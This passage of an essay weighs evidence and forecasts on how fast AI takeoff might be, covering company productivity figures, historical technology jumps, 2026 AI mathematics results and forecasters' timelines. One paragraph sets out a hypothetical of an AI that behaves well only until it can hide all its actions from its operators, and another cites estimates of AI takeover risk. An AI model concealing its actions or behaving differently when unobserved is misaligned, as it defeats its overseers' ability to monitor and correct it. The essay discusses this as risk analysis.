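The drop in loss also doesn't show that ability improved seven times faster, because it covers only code and only pretraining, the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply and emphasised that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A company can therefore make a large advance that leaves pretraining loss unchanged.

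In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

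Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, gave a different account in an interview published on 29 November, calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). AI may have become much more useful between the two statements, or its help may only have offset the rising difficulty of research. The October report deserves more weight for now because it describes a measured trend, while Kavukcuoglu was speaking in an interview.

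### Why the measurements disagree

Engineers' code output has grown far more than any estimate of overall progress. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic added eight times as much code a day to the company's software as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

METR researcher Kwa (2026) tried to estimate the real productivity gain. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding, and that their output is proportional to the square root of the code they produce multiplied by the square root of their other work. Under these assumptions, eight times as much code makes researchers √8, or about 2.8, times as productive.

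The estimate stays between 2.75 and 2.91 over a wide range of assumptions about how well code can replace other kinds of research work. If code replaces other work easily, researchers will have moved more of their time into coding, and part of the eightfold increase comes from those extra hours. If it replaces other work poorly, they will have moved time away from coding, so AI must have made each hour of coding far more productive, as much as 23 times in one of Kwa's cases. But researchers then have more time for everything else, and the two effects almost cancel out.

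Kwa's best guess is lower, about 2.5, because the new code may be worth less than the old. AI may use more lines to do the same job. People also ask it for things they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a tool that displays how a project's tasks depend on one another. Experiments need compute as well as labour, so under Greenblatt's formula even a 2.8-fold gain in researchers' productivity makes research only about 1.8 times as fast.

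By the third quarter, Anthropic's daily code per engineer had risen to over 45 times the 2024 level, according to its October securities filing, as reported by the news site Infobae. Kwa's simplest formula would convert that into a 6.7-fold gain, but varying the assumptions gives anything from about 4-fold to 12-fold. The same range of assumptions barely changed the result for an eightfold increase in code. As AI writes more of the code, counting lines becomes less informative about research.

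People can also misjudge how much AI speeds them up. In a METR experiment in early 2025, experienced open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by about 20%. Today's models are much better and their users more practised, so people may now err in the other direction. A later METR survey (2026) asked people separately about speed and the value of their work. The median answer was that AI made them three times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Both can be right, because people spend some of the time they save on less important tasks.

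Survey design can add further errors. METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the results provided little evidence about risk. The sample was small, the questions were poorly framed, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

Test scores avoid the problem of self-assessment, but tests favour tasks that a computer can grade. They also stop being informative once models solve nearly all the tasks, as is increasingly the case with Anthropic's tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

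Ordinary research work is messier than the tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) examines the length of task that AI can complete 80% of the time, comparing forecasts based on test scores with data from inside OpenAI and Google. For the same models, the estimates from test scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. One estimate for the best models in September was 26.7 hours, but Naam's ratios imply about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

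Naam concludes that AI is much further from replacing researchers than the popular charts suggest. The figures support that conclusion for work that AI must do reliably on its own, but they don't rule out a large speed-up for people working with AI. Suppose a researcher can describe a day's work in five minutes and check the result in ten. If AI succeeds only a third of the time, the researcher still gets a day's work for about 45 minutes of effort, even though the task is far too long for AI to do 80% of the time.

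## Arguments for and against a sudden jump

A sudden jump in AI ability is different from a steeper trend, which is what AI companies' measurements mostly concern. Suppose an index of AI ability has been gaining 10 points a year. If AI begins to help with research and the index gains 20 points a year instead, it will be up by 60 after three years. If a discovery adds 30 points overnight and the old pace then resumes, it will also be up by 60. But the steeper trend takes a year and a half to add the 30 points that the discovery adds overnight, so it gives people more time to adjust.

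Whether a change looks sudden also depends on the timescale. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* notes that world output over the past 10,000 years fits a single accelerating curve, although the Industrial Revolution seems sudden on a scale of millennia.

### Whether a weaker version comes first

Christiano's case for continuity is based on the incentives of developers and investors. Developers try to make AI as useful as they can at every stage, so if an ability is very valuable, they will build a crude version as early as possible, even if it is slow or expensive. In a passage that he and Yudkowsky discuss, Christiano imagines someone raising enough money to train an AI that could take over the world. He argues that it would have made sense six months earlier to raise half as much and train an AI that could merely transform the world, because it would have earned absurd profits in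 the meantime. The most powerful system would therefore arrive in a world that its predecessors had already changed, and rivals would own systems nearly as good.

Christiano applies the same reasoning to self-improvement. He argues that if one AI could set off an explosion within a day, then an AI years earlier could have set one off within a month, and that explosion would have come first. He expects that when AI overtakes people as the main source of AI progress, it will need around a year to double its impact, rather than weeks.

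Yudkowsky accepts that predecessors will exist but doubts they will matter much, because he thinks a design can contain nearly all the right parts and still achieve almost nothing. He asks where to find the company that had 95% of Amazon's ideas and is now worth a tenth as much, or the digital currency that appeared a year before Bitcoin and carried a tenth as many transactions.

He also compares AI to a nuclear chain reaction, where a 0.2% difference in the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces can determine whether the reaction dies out or runs away. With an average of 0.999, the reaction shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its original size after 10,000 generations, while with 1.001 it grows about 22,000-fold.

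But the comparison depends on the generation time. If each generation is 1.001 times as large as the last, a reaction takes 693 generations to double. Neutron generations last a small fraction of a second, so that happens quickly, but if each generation of AI took a month, doubling would take 58 years. An AI feedback loop that had only just crossed the threshold would be hard to notice. For an abrupt takeoff, developers would have to push far past the threshold in a single step. Yudkowsky thinks they might, for instance by giving an exciting prototype ten times as much compute.

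Yudkowsky's other objection is that markets miss opportunities or can't act on them. Regulators might take years to approve self-driving cars based on an AI that could already do far more dangerous things. A company might leave a powerful prototype in the laboratory because earlier versions had been useless. Christiano replies that if a world-ending AI can appear without warning, then products worth $100 billion a year should sometimes do so too. Yudkowsky doesn't expect them to, because of regulation, so the two men struggled to find a prediction that would settle the matter in advance.

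Programming is a fair test, since Yudkowsky himself named it as a lightly regulated field where income might jump. Christiano predicted in 2021 that poor coding assistants would give way to slightly better ones, which would speed up programming greatly before any takeoff. AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies, and customers had paid for weaker versions for years before that. This is much closer to what Christiano predicted, although it doesn't rule out a later jump.

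### Jumps in past technologies

If sudden jumps were common in technology, Christiano would have to explain why AI should be an exception. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, substantially updated in 2020) examines how often such jumps happen. The researchers searched for inventions that sounded abrupt, chose measures that each might have affected, and collected historical data, which gave them 38 trends.

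AI Impacts measured each jump by the number of years it would have taken at the earlier rate of progress, minus the years it actually took. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, and a new invention has now taken it to 800. The gain of 200 equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and it took five years, so it counts as a jump of 95 years. AI Impacts counted jumps of at least ten years, called those of at least a hundred "large", and used judgement to decide which were clearly outside the earlier trend.

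Ten events produced large and clear jumps in at least one measure:

| Event | What jumped | Size in years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | More than 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
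| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | More than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon crossing the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

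Twelve of the 38 trends contained at least one such jump. The researchers were looking for jumps, so this share, about a third, is a loose upper limit for technology in general. On average, a trend had about one large, clear jump per thousand years of data.

Whether progress looks sudden depends heavily on the measure. Nuclear weapons released thousands of times more energy per kilogram than earlier explosives, but AI Impacts found no clear improvement in explosive power per dollar. One commenter on *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* argues that the physics of a chain reaction gets too much credit for the suddenness, because scaling up uranium and plutonium production was also part of the progress. Another objects to choosing measures and time windows until the jump disappears.

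Jumps were also more common in features that were not a product's main purpose. The 16 measures of such features, which include the size of ships, had 4.6 jumps each on average, counting small and doubtful ones, compared with 0.7 for the other measures. The Paris Gun fired a shell about 25 miles up when the earlier record was around one mile, but it was a poor weapon, and perhaps nobody had wanted such a gun before. This fits Christiano's view that large gains are easiest where few people have tried. He attributes the rapid progress of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, to a large laboratory entering a field that individual programmers had led.

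Two of the ten jumps came from gradual progress that crossed a threshold. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) explains that aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903 but couldn't set an Atlantic speed record until they could fly about 1,600 miles. By then they were roughly four times as fast as the fastest ocean liners. Missiles followed the same pattern, because a missile has to travel very fast to get that far. Someone who had followed the speed of rockets could have predicted the jump.

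Whether something counts as a jump also depends on how one extends the earlier trend. The *Great Eastern* was some 400 years ahead of a steady trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of the accelerating curve that warships had been following. Anyone who expects AI progress to accelerate should therefore find fewer jumps than someone who extends a straight line.

A jump often marks the start of a steeper trend. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in growth rate, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. After the 1987 superconductor, for example, the record temperature rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, up from 0.41. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking, but it suggests that a jump in AI would be a reason to expect more fast progress rather than a pause to recover.

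The two AI trends in the study were smooth. Chess ratings from 1984 to 2018 had no ten-year jump, and a rating only four years ahead of trend stood out. AlexNet, the 2012 program that made neural networks dominant in image recognition, was also less than ten years ahead, although the data from before it covered only two years. These results are less reassuring than they sound, because AI now changes so much in a year that a five-year jump would be enormous, and the study would not have counted it.

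### The human case

Yudkowsky argues that a small change in design can bring a vast change in power, since chimpanzees and people are close relatives but only people have built nuclear power stations or travelled to the Moon. Our ancestors evolved abilities for chipping hand axes and outwitting one another, and those abilities also work for nuclear engineering. If natural selection could find such general abilities by changing only a few genes at a time, AI developers might find them too.

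Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting for technology. A process can improve steadily at what it selects for while abilities it doesn't select for change abruptly, and AI developers select for usefulness directly. According to AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, if evolution had been selecting for the things people are now good at, it could probably have produced animals with chimpanzee-sized brains that did those things somewhat worse than people do. Yudkowsky objects that Christiano explains away the one example of general intelligence we have and then returns to smooth progress as the default without arguing for it.

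AI Impacts also questions whether the great change was in individual minds, since people may owe their success more to language and shared knowledge. Modern humans lived for well over 100,000 years before anyone farmed, and a person from that time, raised alone, would not have invented the steam engine. If shared knowledge explains most of the gap, AI has less left to gain from it, because language models learn from a large part of the written record at the start of training.

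Another version of the argument is based on brain size. The human brain is roughly three times as large as a chimpanzee's, so perhaps a modest increase in computing power brings a disproportionate increase in ability. But if extra hardware helped that much, developers would have bought it long before human-level AI, and AI companies have been increasing training compute for years.

Human evolution shows that a general intelligence can develop abilities it was not selected for. It is much weaker evidence about whether such abilities would appear suddenly in AI, which people test and sell at every stage of development.

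### A single missing insight

A jump could also happen if intelligence turned out to depend on one simple idea that nobody has had yet. Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI system that fails until its builders learn a particular training technique. He cites AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which performed far better than specialists had expected by combining many existing ideas.

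Christiano agrees that this happens all the time to individual projects, but he doubts that it happens to the best systems in a crowded field, where builders have already made the easy improvements. AI Impacts adds that large jumps are rare even though people have discovered many simple and valuable things, so the simplicity of an idea is not enough reason to expect a large jump.

The biggest recent change of method, the reasoning models that OpenAI introduced in 2024, supports sceptics of a sudden jump. These models sped up progress, but the gains accumulated over many months. A missing piece might still have a more abrupt effect if everything else were already in place. This is easiest to see in tasks with many steps.

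### Gradual gains and abrupt abilities

Suppose a task has 100 steps, one mistake ruins the result, and mistakes are independent. An AI that gets each step right 90% of the time would complete the whole task about once in 38,000 attempts (0.9¹⁰⁰). The table shows what happens if its per-step error rate then halves every year.

| Year | Success on one step | Success on 10 steps | Success on 100 steps |
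|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 1 | 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 97.5% | 78% | 8% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 88% | 28% |
| 4 | 99.4% | 94% | 53% |
| 5 | 99.7% | 97% | 73% |

Tests of the full task would show no progress for a year or more and then a rapid rise from failure to usefulness, even though the underlying skill had not jumped. Tests of single steps would show only small, slowing improvements over the same period.

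A real jump is also possible in this model. Suppose an AI makes an error in 5% of steps and then learns to notice and correct nine out of ten of its errors. Its effective error rate falls to 0.5%, and its success rate on the 100-step task rises from 0.6% to 61%, a gain that would otherwise take more than three years of steady progress.

In 2022 and 2023, AI researchers argued about this kind of effect. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if small models lacked it and larger ones had it. Small versions of GPT-3, for instance, scored close to zero on arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, while the largest did much better. Wei and colleagues argued that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from the results of small models.

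In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that the scoring caused many of these apparent jumps. On one large collection of tests, over 92% of the emergent abilities appeared under two scoring methods, neither of which gave credit for an almost correct answer. When the researchers gave partial credit for arithmetic, scores rose smoothly instead of suddenly.

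Later work found that scoring did not fully explain the jumps. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) trained models of different sizes and compared them by pretraining loss. On some tests, performance stayed at the level of guessing until loss fell below a certain value and then improved, even with scoring that rewarded partial progress. Charlie Snell and colleagues (2024) found that giving small models extra training on a task made the ability appear earlier. In some cases, this predicted when the ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much compute.

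Giving AIs partial credit on tests helps people forecast an ability, but the score doesn't always reflect what the ability is worth. A proof with one false step is invalid, and a cyberattack that almost works may do no harm. In a more troubling example from Yudkowsky, an AI that can hide only 95% of what it is doing from its operators has a reason to behave well, but it may lose that reason once it is sure it can hide everything. A small gain in ability could then bring a large change in behaviour.

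Jobs also have thresholds, because AI can't replace a person completely until it is good enough at every part of the job. By then, it will be far better than a person at some parts. A self-driving car that is safe enough for every road might be much better than any human driver at noticing bicycles. AI Impacts objects that new technology rarely has to replace people all at once, since it can do some of the work while they do the rest. That would spread the change over years, unless companies found it too awkward to divide work between people and AI.

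### Overhang

An overhang is a stock of unused inputs that lets AI ability jump once a missing input becomes available. The most familiar example is a compute overhang. Whoever trains the first human-level AI will already own enough chips to run a great many copies of it, so the number of human-level AIs might jump within days.

AI Impacts thinks the argument from copying assumes its conclusion, because copying would only enlarge a jump that already existed. Developers can copy any software cheaply, but a new music player doesn't transform the world, because it replaces a slightly worse one that was already on every computer. The first human-level AI would likewise replace slightly weaker AI running on the same chips.

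People sometimes cite overhang as a reason against pausing AI development. Suppose the compute in the largest training runs normally grows fourfold a year, and a two-year pause stops such runs while factories keep making chips. When the pause ended, a company could train a model with 16 times as much compute as the largest model before the pause. Gains that would have come in several steps over two years might then arrive in a single step.

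But that leap would only return AI to its old trend, leaving it no more capable on any given date than it would have been without the pause. People would, however, lose the chance to study and use the intermediate models. The stock of chips would probably be smaller than the example assumes, because companies that couldn't train larger models would have less reason to buy chips, although they would still need some to serve customers. Algorithms would also improve more slowly if the pause covered large experiments. A pause could also end gradually. If each new run took three months and could use at most four times the compute of the last, the 16-fold increase would take two runs over six months. That is more gradual than one leap, but still much faster than the two years the increase would have taken without the pause.

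Christiano describes an overhang of AI labour rather than chips. He generally expects gradual progress, but thinks a sudden takeoff very likely if people refuse to use AI for AI research, or are unable to, and then one day start, because all the help they had gone without would become available at once. The leading companies are not building up such an overhang now, since they use AI in research as soon as it is useful. A long ban on that use would create one, particularly if other work kept making AI more capable.

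OpenAI's recent history may include a small real example of an overhang. If the steep fall in its pretraining loss came from a backlog of untested ideas and unused compute, as gw suggests, then the overhang built up over about two years. OpenAI used it up over months of new models, so progress sped up rather than jumping all at once.

### The mathematics results of 2026

The recent development that is hardest for the gradual view to explain comes from mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that these papers fully solve 63% of the problems and settle special cases of another 27%. They cover 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, as ranked by AI.

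An OpenAI model made the first substantial progress on the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Their spacing depends on where the zeta function equals zero. The relevant zeros lie in a vertical strip, and the hypothesis is that they are all on its centre line. Mathematicians had excluded only a narrowing sliver at the edges, but the model proved that an eighth of the strip on each side contains no zeros. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, settled the full hypothesis 45 days later, on 20 November.

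Mathematicians experienced this as a jump. Tim Santens wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that he had thought the October result on the zeta function was "complete science fiction". The excluded part of the strip had stayed at essentially zero since the nineteenth century, then grew to a quarter of the strip. AI Impacts doesn't count such cases, because any first step up from zero is infinitely large compared with the earlier trend.

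Mathematical knowledge can jump even when AI's abilities improve gradually. AI had been getting better at mathematics for years. Five years earlier, as Leech and colleagues recall, it struggled with word problems for schoolchildren. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. An OpenAI researcher quoted in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* placed the Olympiad at the end of a series of tests whose problems take the best people about 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 minutes each. Two more tenfold steps would reach 10,000 minutes, or about four working weeks.

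The gold medal was itself a threshold. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the models solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold, and that those five were no harder than problems AI could already solve. In early 2022, Christiano had given AI an 8% chance of winning gold by 2025, and Yudkowsky had given it more than 16%. The result favours Yudkowsky's forecast by at least two to one, but it is evidence about how soon AI would win gold, not about whether its abilities would jump.

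The October release followed other important results, though these came only months before it. By late July 2026, language models had found counterexamples to several long-standing conjectures in one week, according to Hampshire's *The Dark Night of Mathematics* (2026). In August, Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) described the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős as the source of AI's greatest mathematical successes so far. In September, OpenAI's agents built on earlier human research to reach a proposed solution to another major problem in 88 hours, according to Awan's *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?* (2026).

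Its size is also partly due to OpenAI's approach. The company gave its model about 4,000 problems, and the model fully solved around 230, or 6%. Leech and colleagues estimate that a typical result took three hours of ordinary computing and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. If failures cost about the same, all the attempts together cost between $400,000 and $4 million. At that price, a company can try problems from a large part of mathematics at once and publish all the results on the same day.

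The number of problems AI solves can rise sharply even if AI improves steadily, and a 6% success rate might mean only that it has reached the easier end of a large collection. Suppose the difficulty of the 4,000 problems follows a bell curve, and each new model improves by one standard deviation. If one model solves about 240 of them, the model before it would have solved 22, and the one before that a single problem. The next would solve over 1,100.

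The methods support the same conclusion. Leech and colleagues report that the paper on the zeta function describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. The mathematician Roman Sauer recognised one of his favourite tricks in OpenAI's solutions to two completely unrelated problems. AI seems to have combined known ideas across fields more widely than any person could, which doesn't require a new kind of intelligence. But the bell curve explains the zeta result less well than the other 371 results. OpenAI did not obtain it by its standard procedure, and the number theorist Frank Calegari called it an intermediate result that nobody imagined proving without also proving the full hypothesis.

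On balance, a steep trend crossing a threshold explains most of what happened, and that trend may have steepened in 2026, as the trend in OpenAI's pretraining loss did. A modest jump during the summer is also consistent with the evidence, because nobody had been measuring AI on research mathematics consistently enough to rule one out. Economic figures would not have revealed one either. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) says he knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, although he expects some to follow once people understand the ideas.

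Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes a test that may provide better evidence. It consists of 68 significant Erdős problems that were open in August 2026, each written in the proof-checking language Lean. AI has to prove or disprove them within a fixed budget, which helps show whether a higher score comes from a better model or from more effort. If ability is rising smoothly, successive models should solve the easier problems first and the harder ones later. A jump would be the more likely explanation if one model solved both easy and hard problems after the previous model had solved almost none.

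## How long forecasters expect takeoff to last

Most AI forecasts give a date for one milestone, such as AI that can do all AI research, but don't estimate how soon the next would follow. Only a few forecasters have specified both a start and an end for takeoff.

### Forecasts with a start and an end

In 2023 Davidson published probabilities for the time between AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily do all of them. Assuming that AI gets that far by 2100, he gave these chances:

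| Length of takeoff | Probability |
|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 10% |
| Under 1 year | 25% |
| Under 3 years | 50% |
| Under 10 years | 80% |

He expected superintelligence to follow less than a year later, unless people chose to go more slowly.

Davidson drew on simulations in which spending on AI rises and AI gradually takes over research on software and chips. He called his numbers "not robust", and they depend heavily on how much computation it takes to train human-level AI. His median estimate of that requirement was 10³⁶ arithmetic operations with the algorithms of 2020. If his median were 10³¹, he would give a 40% chance that takeoff would last under one year and a 70% chance that it would last under three. So anyone who thought in 2023 that human-level AI was close had a reason to expect a faster takeoff.

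In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a single course of events instead of a range. They wrote the scenario one period at a time, using trends, war games and expert comments. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, AI in the scenario passes human level around the middle of 2027 and becomes superintelligent by early 2028. The step from full coding automation to superintelligence takes about a year.

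The group considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but their median dates were somewhat later. Many readers mistook 2027 for the date by which the group expected AGI. A forecaster who gives 2027 a 20% chance and spreads the other 80% thinly over the following decades considers 2027 the most likely year, but still thinks AGI will probably come later.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo gave their own medians for the same step. Kokotajlo expected it to take about one year, starting in 2029, and Lifland about two years, starting in the early 2030s.

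### The November 2026 revision

The AI Futures Project moved its forecast for full coding automation later and then earlier within a year. Its December 2025 model put this milestone three to five years later than the model behind AI 2027 had, in large part because the forecasters now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers, was then late 2029. It moved to mid-2028 in April 2026, when Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) found in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that coding agents had improved faster than they expected.

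By August it was November 2027. The forecasters were still far apart, though they shared a model and much of their evidence. Lifland and colleagues reported these dates for the Automated Coder:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

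A simplified version of the model shows why small differences in judgement can move the forecast by months. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast (an uplift of 2), that the gain beyond normal speed (uplift minus 1) doubled every five months, and that the Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the milestone arrives in May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, it arrives in November 2027.

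In the August update, the forecasters also lowered their probability of very fast takeoffs, because they began accounting for the time a company needs to train a new model before it benefits from better software.

METR then published its assessment of Anthropic, estimating that progress there was about twice as fast as before and that AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast. Splitting the doubling on a logarithmic scale gives nearly the same figure, because a factor of 2^0.8 (1.74) from AI and a factor of 2^0.2 (1.15) from everything else multiply to 2. METR would not have been surprised if overall progress were 1.3 or 3 times as fast, in which case the same calculation would give 1.2 or 2.4 for AI alone.

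Less than three months earlier, the forecasters had thought an AI-driven acceleration this large was very unlikely by November. The model put the chance below 4% even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three. The AI 2027 scenario reaches the same acceleration only about five months later.

Lifland and colleagues then estimated when a Superhuman AI Researcher, AI that can take over a company's AI research from people, would arrive.

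| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the trend in how much of Anthropic's R&D is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's help per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
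| Use a simple model by Davidson, assuming that software alone can drive an explosion | During 2027 |
| Run the AI Futures Model and keep only the runs with a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Several of these methods rely on figures from Anthropic, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. The February date is especially uncertain. With Kokotajlo's settings, the filter discards about 96% or more of the runs, and the remaining runs are ones where the model's assumptions happened to take unusual values. When the forecasters also required a 1.2-fold acceleration in May 2026, the date moved later, because most of the remaining runs had been speeding up more abruptly than that. The forecasters looked for the fault that had made their model miss the acceleration but reached no firm conclusion.

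All of the forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher during 2027, and they give Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Together, these forecasts imply a short takeoff. For example, a forecaster might give a 70% chance of the AI researcher by the end of 2027 and a 50% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI by then. That forecaster must think that if the researcher arrives in 2027, there is about a 71% chance that AI will match top experts in nearly everything by the end of that year.

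### Other forecasts, and what they disagree about

Several people gave new forecasts in November. Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, but that progress in mathematics and evidence of faster AI research had changed his mind. Christiano gave his odds in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), and Erdil and Kokotajlo compared theirs in the debate Patel hosted.

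| Forecast | Start | End | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks | AI able to do all of them | Simulations and judgement | Median of 3 years |
| AI 2027, April 2025 | Full coding automation | Superintelligence | Scenario | About 1 year |
| Kokotajlo, February 2026 | Full coding automation | Superintelligence | Model and judgement | Median of about 1 year |
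| Lifland, February 2026 | Full coding automation | Superintelligence | Model and judgement | Median of about 2 years |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | None | AI able to do all AI research | Judgement | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | None | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Extrapolation, model and judgement | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI as good as the best human AI researchers | AI as good as the best experts in every field | Argument from recent progress | Start within a couple of years, end by 2030 |
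| Christiano, November 2026 | None | Superintelligence | Judgement | About 1 in 3 within a year |
| Erdil, November 2026 | None | Full automation | Judgement | Median of 2040 |

The forecasts differ in their assumptions as well as their milestones. The AI Futures Project and Christiano assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, and Davidson's figures apply only if AI that can do all cognitive tasks arrives by 2100.

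The forecasts differ partly because they use different milestones. Erdil's median of 2040 is for full automation, which may include physical work, whereas the AI Futures Project's milestone covers only cognitive tasks.

Erdil gives a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, while Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. They mainly disagree about how much AI research would accelerate with a fixed stock of chips and data. Erdil doubts that better AI could use the same resources to make, say, ten years of progress in six months. So their dates differ mostly because they disagree about how long takeoff would last. If Erdil came to believe that such rapid acceleration was possible, his 2040 median would presumably become much earlier.

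*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) also asks whether more AI research is enough to get from AI that speeds up this research to AI that matches experts in everything. The AI Futures Project treats that step as more of the same research, but people with long timelines often think AI would need new data from each of the other fields. METR measured how much AI speeds up AI research, and its report contains no evidence on the later step, so it shouldn't persuade someone who already expected progress to stall there.

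Tadepalli also doubts that AI is helping as much as Anthropic's staff say. If AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its compute for experiments, than lose its best models. When OpenAI gave its own staff a similar choice, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its compute, to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that these answers imply that the latest AI makes researchers about 1.3 times as fast and overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. These estimates leave out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave, so the full effect is larger, but it would have to be much larger to reach 1.7.

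Mowshowitz disagrees with the AI Futures Project almost only about dates. Like them, he expects much broader AI to follow quickly once AI can do all AI research, but he puts the chance of reaching that point in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. Christiano's one-in-three estimate is also compatible with thinking that superintelligence probably won't arrive within the year. He put the risk of an AI takeover during that time closer to 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed.

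### What AI researchers said in interviews

Most published forecasts come from people who chose to make them. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously done so, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and non-profits. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered whether AI would automate AI research, what might hold it back, and the risks.

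Seventeen of the researchers interviewed described the same route, in which AI becomes excellent at programming, then does parts of research, then whole projects, but they disagreed about what happens next. Only two clearly rejected the possibility of recursive self-improvement, though researchers raised technical doubts about explosive growth in 16 interviews. They mentioned a shortage of compute in 11 interviews and a shortage of data in five. Fifteen distinguished between carrying out research and having good ideas, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

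Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating their work, while academics more often expected major obstacles. To explain the divide, people at the companies said they had watched one sceptical argument after another fail, and that strong believers tend to leave universities for the companies. More sceptical participants pointed out that the companies need to impress investors. One student said that people who bring up an intelligence explosion at a university risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

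The interviews are better evidence of why people disagree than of how many hold each view. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 (about 14%) took part. They found seven of those 25 by searching for papers on topics such as intelligence explosions. The answers also predate the acceleration that METR measured.

### How earlier forecasts have turned out

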